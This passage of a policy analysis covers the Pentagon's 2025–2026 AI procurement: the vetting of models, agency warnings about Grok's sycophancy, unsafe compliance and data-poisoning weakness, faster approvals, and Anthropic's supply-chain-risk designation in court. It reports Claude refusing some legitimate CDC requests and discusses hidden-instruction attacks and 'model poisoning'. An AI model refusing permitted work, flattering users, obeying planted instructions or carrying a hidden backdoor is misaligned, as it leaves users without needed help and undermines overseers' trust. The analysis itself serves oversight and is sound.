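When DefenseScoop asked how CDAO had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, an official said the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work. The official mentioned "risk management practices" but gave no details of any tests. Khlaaf thought the awards had come too quickly for a proper assessment and the models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems. She based this on published evaluations, not on tests of the Pentagon's prototypes.

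The Pentagon's order of events is defensible for a prototype, since officials often build one to find out whether a technology works. Khlaaf accepts that some experimental projects may not need a full assessment first, but she thinks these agreements do need one, because CDAO announced them as a response to "critical national security challenges" and because even an experiment can expose military data. Shanahan was happy for staff to "play around with" the models, but said the Pentagon must have confidence in them before operational use, based on both the companies' own test results and tests by the government.

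Shanahan's combination seems right, because developers and independent testers can check different things. The developer can report how a model behaved in its own laboratory, and an independent tester can check whether the version the Pentagon received behaves the same way with military data, users and connected software. The tester can try to extract the training data, or hide instructions in a document to see whether the model follows them. The tester can also publish or report a bad result without losing a sale. But independent testing will only make a difference if the tester has enough time and someone with the authority to delay the model reads the results.

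A developer can change a model's behaviour after it has passed its tests. Khlaaf cited an incident shortly before the July awards, when xAI changed the standing instructions for its Grok model and the model began praising Hitler. The Pentagon would therefore need to repeat at least some tests after each update, which would be hard to fit into the 30-day target it later set for new models.

Anthropic did offer DefenseScoop some outside evidence, citing public leaderboards on which its models did well at resisting manipulation and a certification under an international standard for managing AI. This evidence is useful, but the leaderboards do not test models on the Pentagon's data, and the certification covers the company's procedures rather than its models. Outside reviews of developers' safety policies are limited in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),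 for example, assesses the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Such a review can show that a company has promised too little, but only testing can show whether a model soldiers use leaks secrets.

Thorough testing creates its own security problem. Testers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings and retrain it to see what it is capable of, neither of which they can do by asking it questions. But if the developer gives them a copy of the weights, there is another copy to protect. Having the testers work on the developer's machines would keep the weights in one place, but the developer might be able to watch the tests and learn what the Pentagon was looking for.

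## Grok on classified networks and the warnings of two agencies

Two federal agencies examined xAI's model Grok before the Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to use it on classified networks, and staff at both reportedly found serious problems. Most of what is known comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the work. One agency's review is classified, and the other circulated its report internally.

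### What the agencies reportedly found

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and helps protect government networks, reviewed several language models in November 2024. According to the Journal's sources, the reviewers concluded that Grok raised particular security concerns that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. Their conclusion deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

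Nobody has said publicly what the concerns were. They could have involved Grok's behaviour, xAI's data handling or its network security, and each would need a different fix. The review was 15 months old when the Pentagon made its decision. xAI had released newer models by then, so it may have corrected some of the faults and introduced others.

At the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, a team that studies AI sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures went beyond rare cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok too often did what users asked when it should have refused. Futurism's summary of the Journal's article says the GSA also considered Grok too easy to manipulate and sycophantic, or too eager to please the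 user. The concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst.

"Unguarded" probably means that the team tested Grok without the filters and instructions that a customer can add. If so, the team learned more about the model itself than about how a carefully configured military version would behave.

The GSA was also promoting Grok. In September 2025 it announced that every federal agency could buy access to Grok for 42 cents for 18 months, with an upgrade path to the government's standard cloud security authorisation (GSA, 2025). In early 2026 GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, a site where federal employees try out AI models. But the site did not offer Grok, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA procurement official, said the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule", apparently a reference to its list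 of approved purchases.

Some Pentagon staff also had doubts. Under President Biden, CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok. The Journal's sources said officials found it hard to trace the model's training data, thought its safety guardrails were weak, and believed xAI had not done enough to look for flaws by attacking its own model. Later, a team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. Johnson left in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter, though he did not confirm this.

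People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that recent tests showed it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, the planting of material in a model's training data so that it later misbehaves. They did not say who ran the tests, how, or how much worse Grok did. This weakness is hard to measure by questioning a finished model, so the testers may have measured something else, such as how easily false documents swayed Grok's answers. That weakness would still matter to an intelligence analyst who uses Grok to read enemy propaganda, but xAI would have to fix it differently.

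Some officials thought Grok's behaviour was useful for war games because it imitated an adversary well. A model that readily says alarming things may suit that task but be a poor choice for advising a commander.

### How xAI was chosen

The Pentagon began planning its frontier AI project under Biden, and xAI joined late. NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition* reported that the plans still did not include Grok in March 2025. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead at CDAO, said there had been no talks with xAI before he left that month, according to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*. A former Pentagon contracting official said the award "came out of nowhere".

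On 21 May 2025 Hegseth met xAI founder Elon Musk and members of the company's team at the Pentagon, according to The Star's *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* (2025). Musk had been working for the Trump administration as a special government employee and leading its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). xAI announced its award less than two months after the meeting. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) noted that the company had most recently been in the news because Grok had praised Hitler.

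The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that Musk's position won the contract. xAI was one of very few American companies training frontier models, and the Pentagon had good reason to want a fourth competitor. For security, it matters more that CDAO had considered the other companies for months and may have had only weeks for xAI. The office had also rejected Grok under the previous administration, and officials have not publicly explained which of its earlier objections xAI had answered.

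In mid-February 2026, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over limits on military use, which made its talks with other developers more urgent. Within days, it had agreed to use Grok in classified settings. xAI agreed to let the military use the model for any lawful purpose, a term Anthropic had refused.

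### Senator Warren's letters

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about xAI in September 2025 and again in March 2026. Her first letter mostly concerned how the Pentagon had chosen the company. According to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), she asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, whether DOGE had reviewed it, and who would be accountable if Grok caused a security failure.

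She also pointed out that Musk had had access to sensitive data on contracts, national security and government personnel. She saw no sign that the contract limited his use of such data, including data about his competitors. Her concern about the contract is reasonable, but she presented no evidence that Musk had passed any data to xAI.

Warren (2026) sent the second letter on 15 March, after the Journal's report, and concentrated on the classified deployment. She warned that Grok might leak military secrets, citing the hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations found in Google's search results in 2025. That incident suggests xAI handled its users' privacy poorly, but a search engine can only list pages on the public internet, and a classified network is cut off from it. Grok could leak secrets there in other ways, for example by showing one user's documents to a colleague who is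 not cleared to see them. To find out whether it does, testers would have to examine the classified system and the records that leave it.

Her concern about manipulation through false or biased data was based on the Journal's anonymous sources. But Grok is unusually exposed to this problem, because Musk had invited users of his social network X to help train it, and some responded with conspiracy theories and disinformation. A foreign government could post such material too. Disconnecting the model from the internet afterwards would not remove what it had already learned.

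The evidence of weak guardrails is much stronger. Grok had produced antisemitic posts and reportedly given advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks. Warren also cited researchers' estimate that it had generated more than three million sexual images, over 23,000 of them of children. These outputs did serious harm, but they do not show that an intruder could steal secrets through Grok. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, the Pentagon advertised reasoning modes, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" for its own version, not image generation.

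Harmful output can still point to a security problem. A model that does nearly anything a user asks may also obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document, and it could do real damage if it can send messages or change files. The GSA's finding of "unsafe compliance" is therefore a good reason to test the military version for this weakness, but it doesn't establish that the military version has it.

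Warren's strongest point was her request for documents. She wrote that it was unclear what assurances xAI had given about its safeguards and data handling, or whether the Pentagon had evaluated them before agreeing to the deployment. She asked for the agreement itself, a summary of the NSA's and GSA's concerns with the remedy for each, and a description of any testing. The Pentagon could have answered these requests in a classified letter without helping an enemy.

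Neither the Pentagon nor xAI has publicly answered the technical points. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, when asked about the first letter, said only that the department replies to members of Congress directly. After the Journal's report, another spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI a "national champion" and said he looked forward to having Grok on GenAI.mil. xAI did not respond to either outlet. Warren had asked for answers by 30 March, and in July she was still complaining about how little the Pentagon had told Congress about its AI contracts.

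### How approval became faster

The Pentagon has a serious argument for speed. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said that getting an authority to operate can take up to two years, by which time a model is out of date (GovCIO, *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems while critical fixes awaited approval. In his January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

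The evidence for the best-known figure on faster admission to classified systems is thin. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported that, according to newer AI suppliers, admission to secret and top-secret systems now took less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. In an earlier Reuters article, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026), Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of the start-up EdgeRunner AI, said the military had told the company that it could reach level 6 within three months. This was a forecast, not a completed approval, and neither article gives a figure for Grok.

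No official has published a list of the checks that new suppliers now skip or finish sooner, but the Pentagon's policies give some idea of them. Hegseth's memo calls for "rapid ATO reciprocity", which means that one office accepts another's authority to operate (ATO) instead of repeating the assessment. This loses little security if the first assessment was good. CSET found, however, that reciprocity had so far achieved less than intended.

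The Pentagon is also trying to shorten the paperwork. Stanley's office is testing AI agents that write compliance documents. GovCIO's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, wants to replace periodic reviews with continuous monitoring. But GovConWire quotes the Pentagon's security chief as saying that the main reform would arrive "over the coming months", so that reform cannot explain all of the promised speed.

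Much of the time saved may have come from ending delays in which nobody was testing anything. A general who takes an interest can end such delays without weakening any tests. CSET found that the first half of the approval process takes new companies the most time and that reformers have barely touched it. A company may struggle to identify an official with the authority and the time to assess its product. EdgeRunner had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, which was signed within weeks of the dispute with Anthropic becoming public. Saltsman suspected a connection but could not prove it.

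In the memo, Hegseth named testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to be eliminated, and the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive some of these requirements. But he did not abolish the authority to operate or exempt suppliers from the building and staff clearances that level 6 requires. No waiver for Grok has become public.

CSET supports faster approval but rejects a Pentagon advisory board's proposal to skip compliance checks before authorisation, because a financial penalty cannot undo the loss of sensitive data. The same objection applies to Stanley's approach of fielding a product when it is 80 per cent ready and fixing it in use. That approach is sensible for a tool that fills in travel forms but riskier for one that handles classified information. CSET also calls the existing process "compliance theater", because the assessors seldom understand both the software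 and the threats to it. Such assessors might have missed Grok's faults even if they had taken two years.

### The agreements of 1 May 2026

By spring the Pentagon had more suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on networks at levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, by then owned xAI. According to ABC7's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, NVIDIA and Reflection were new to classified work, and the backers of Reflection, a start-up, include a firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Both companies make open models, which others can download and build on.

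A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were under contract while others were still settling the details, so the announcement did not mean that all these products were already in use. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, specifies "lawful operational use", so these companies seem to have given the Pentagon the freedom that Anthropic had refused it.

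These agreements should have given the Pentagon more leverage over xAI. In February it was preparing to expel Anthropic, its only supplier of a model for classified work, and neither Google nor OpenAI had approval for such work. xAI was available and had accepted the terms. If the Pentagon had refused to proceed until xAI corrected the faults reported by the NSA and GSA, it might have had no replacement for Claude. By May it could have required xAI to correct them first and used another company's model in the meantime.

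It is unknown whether officials used that power, and their instructions gave them little reason to. Hegseth's memo requires CDAO to report every month on how fast its main projects deploy AI, and bases future funding mainly on how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. An official who delays a model to have a fault fixed will look worse on the first measure and possibly on the second. The memo sets no comparable target for finding or repairing faults.

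The GSA left Grok on its purchasing list but kept it off USAi. This was milder than cancelling a contract, and xAI could still gain USAi's users by improving Grok. The Pentagon could similarly restrict Grok's use, for example by allowing it in war games but not in intelligence analysis until the NSA has repeated its 2024 review on the current version.

Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, says that Forst took his concerns to the White House, and that its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then called xAI for an explanation. The company reportedly told her that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. If this second-hand account is right, xAI responded to pressure, but from a political office that may not have had the technical staff to check the company's answer. A contract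 could instead have named the faults, set a deadline and given testers the right to verify the repairs.

In June the White House ordered agencies to develop baseline security practices for AI and standard methods of testing it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. Officials could use these to set such conditions, but the order came about four months after the Pentagon agreed to take Grok.

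Grok joined GenAI.mil on 31 August, more than eight months after officials said it would soon follow Gemini. The Pentagon suggested using it for market research and managing supplies. ChatGPT arrived the same day after a similar wait, so the delay is not good evidence that the Pentagon held Grok back for repairs. DefenseScoop reported that both products had cleared level 5, the highest grade for unclassified data. That approval mainly concerns the security of the service that hosts the model, so a model can pass and still be sycophantic, easily misled or too ready to obey.

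## Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on what the military could do with Claude, so it refused the contract term that xAI accepted. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that someone could use a supplier's product to harm or disrupt government systems. The finding allows agencies to exclude the supplier. Officials argued that a developer able to train its model to refuse tasks might also make it fail during a war. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one statute, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under another.

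### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before the dispute, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision.

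In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

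Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning about its product's weaknesses, which a buyer would normally want to hear, while its limit on surveillance was more a judgement about what a government ought to do. The Pentagon responded to both by saying that a private company should have no veto over lawful military decisions. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

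Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since invoking the Act would treat Claude as essential even though the designation would treat it as too dangerous to use.

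Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### Two statutes

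Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

The designation relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), also covers other agencies. The definitions below come from Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

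| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared act | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Feared effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
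| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes also require the Pentagon to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

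Legal challenges under FASCSA go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation and the February orders on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict" and saw the harm to Anthropic as a contained financial risk. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon work despite the California ruling.

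### The Pentagon's account of the danger

Michael, who had also been the Pentagon's negotiator, set out its reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced it. He wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, sought a role in approving operations, criticised the Pentagon in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

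In Lin's account of the memo, Michael based his case against Anthropic's people on their public statements and a question one executive asked, not on poor vetting, foreign agents or stolen secrets. The Pentagon also had a contractor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

The most alarming allegation was that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a battle. Lin found nothing in the government's record that explained how Anthropic could do this. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, told the court that a deployed model is static, and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the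 recording system cannot interfere with the model.

Ramasamy had an obvious interest in saying so. But the Pentagon and its contractors could have checked their own systems for a connection to Anthropic, and they offered no evidence of one. On 17 March Michael considered it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only updates. Government lawyers later told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also describes the claim as abandoned. Michael's warning about "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, also fails because a static model does not take in new data from its developer.

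The government's lawyers made a fallback argument about the models that Anthropic might deliver in future. The company cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. During training, it could secretly build in behaviour that the Pentagon does not want, which the lawyers called "model poisoning". This is possible, but any other developer could do the same.

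The Pentagon has some protection against a planted fault. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and try it on prompts that resemble real work. The Pentagon then decides whether to install it. The government gave Lin no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault, but they could, since a tester may never try the prompt that triggers it. The Pentagon also said it was auditing the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

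The D.C. Circuit relied on the fact that Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as balancing helpfulness against harm. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

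Lin, by contrast, accepted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on military use. The two judges may have been considering different stages, since Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery but could train the next one to refuse more. Still, training a model not to help with nerve gas shows only that a company can build in a refusal, not that it has built in, or plans to build in, refusals that match its two contract limits. Testers could look for such refusals by asking the model to do the prohibited tasks, which is much easier when the developer has announced the refusals than when they are secret.

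The Pentagon had better evidence that Claude sometimes refuses government work. In 2025, Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble questions about weapons. The CDC was using the commercial version, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

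These refusals are a fair reason to worry about reliability. A safeguard against terrorists can also obstruct a government scientist, and in a war there may be no time to call the developer. But the CDC case suggests an ordinary remedy, which is to give each agency the right version of the model and test it on that agency's work. The case is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military model.

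More seriously, Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic submitted press reports identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The D.C. Circuit saw this as a dispute about whether the contract allowed the operation, one that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

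Lin gave it less weight. The government's record did not establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A contract dispute also cannot disable a static model. But it can make a commander hesitate or give a supplier grounds to complain afterwards, so the Pentagon faced real uncertainty even if there was no technical danger.

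The allegation about approving operations came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any wider role. An exception would have given the Pentagon more freedom than the written terms did, but Michael's objection to real-time calls was reasonable, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone.

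Finally, Michael argued that AI models are too opaque to inspect. This is true of all the frontier models the Pentagon buys, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other. A buyer who cannot inspect a product has to place more trust in its maker, so the Pentagon can reasonably care about a developer's attitude. But its main evidence of a bad attitude was that Anthropic had argued with it in public, which a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to avoid.

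### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the Pentagon's actions, the government had to prove that it would have taken them regardless of that speech. Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had not proved this.

She found much of the evidence in the officials' own statements. When he announced the designation, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael listed the company's increasingly hostile conduct "through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Anthropic had worked under its two limits for two years without the Pentagon calling it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and carried out the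 threat the day after Amodei's public refusal.

The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, which would be a natural reason to end a contract. But its lawyers undermined this explanation by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

Michael's conduct was also hard to reconcile with his memo. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with advanced hacking skills. The government could have decided that Mythos was worth the risk, but it gave Lin no evidence that it had.

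Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as sabotage, and reasoned that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it used Michael's instead. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one.

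The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also held that officials had violated the company's right to due process by acting before it could answer the allegations. She thought a reply would have mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

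Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". His argument would justify replacing Anthropic, which Lin allowed, but it does less to justify a ban covering agencies that have no military role.

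### Why the D.C. Circuit did not require malice

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The outcome depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the words before it in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress was concerned with people who meant harm. The majority answered that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. A person can innocently manipulate a tool or a spreadsheet, for example.

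On that reading, the law applies to what a supplier does to its product, regardless of motive, and Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a mere risk. He added that the court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

The majority could accept Lin's reading of Section 3252 and still rule for the Pentagon, because that law refers to an "adversary" while FASCSA refers to "any person". It held that Claude's built-in restrictions, its past refusals and the dispute over the operation gave the Pentagon "ample support" for finding a risk. It also found the process fair, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let the company contest them afterwards.

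The two courts are harder to reconcile on free speech. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The courts may differ partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was judging a package that included a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, and a refused contract term cannot easily explain either. The D.C. Circuit was judging only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which the refused term explains more plausibly. But the reasons for that exclusion also came largely from Michael's memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Michael had cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as one of them.

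Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product was not such a threat. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

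The majority's argument about who can pose a risk is stronger, since "any person" plainly includes an American company. Henderson's concern about the law's limits is more persuasive. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every software company arranges how its product operates. If that counts as manipulation, a supplier's main remaining protection is the requirement that its exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would suffice. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon on such questions during a war.

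On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had extended a law about hostile foreign actors to "every government contractor". It also challenged the rulings on notice, due process and retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

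The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the exclusion remained in force.

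### When a safety limit counts as a security risk

The ruling gives the Pentagon a legal basis for treating a developer's safety training as a threat to its systems. An official must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary, so not every refusal is a supply-chain risk. But if a developer and the Pentagon cannot agree on limits to what the model will do, the developer could lose the contract, and the Pentagon can also bar other contractors from using the model in defence work.

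This could lead developers to abandon limits they believe are necessary. Suppose a company's engineers think its model confuses ambulances with military trucks. Refusing to let the model choose targets would protect civilians and soldiers, but might put the company's defence business at risk. Large developers can probably afford to refuse. Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A start-up that depends on military customers would find refusing much harder.

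Developers might also keep their limits but talk about them less. The D.C. Circuit cited Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Michael cited its public statements. A developer that built in the same refusals without mentioning them would give officials less evidence against it. It would also be a worse supplier, because soldiers might discover the refusals during an operation. The risk of being caught discourages this somewhat, since a developer found hiding refusals would look much more like a saboteur than Anthropic does. Still, the Pentagon needs suppliers to tell it what their models will not do, and it has made doing so riskier for them.

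Others in the industry have expressed similar fears. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the Pentagon's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations told her that their members faced cancelled contracts and a "compliance crisis" over products that already contained Anthropic's work. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), one of those associations, CCIA, criticised the later ruling for widening the definition of risk and leaving contractors more uncertain. The associations represent companies that want to sell to the government with as few conditions as possible, but the disruption they describe follows directly from the order.

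The Pentagon replies that it cannot depend on a supplier that may refuse its requests. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that the military "needs full access" to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. A general planning an operation also needs to know in advance which tools will work. If several suppliers each set their own limits, an officer might have to check a different list for every model.

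That is a good reason not to buy Claude, and Anthropic never claimed that the Pentagon had to buy it. The dispute is about whether the Pentagon also needed the supply-chain label. The Pentagon's lawyers said that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. This argument has some force, because Claude reached classified networks inside another company's product. Lin pointed out that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has formally barred. However, those rules make an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, so they might not have covered every use of Claude.

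Michael has since described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the court documents do. On 20 November he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, Freedom Bunker reported. But according to RedState's account of the appeals ruling, Anthropic had permitted the use of Claude for weapons development. Michael may have been referring to the company's ordinary commercial terms.

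### Dependence on Claude

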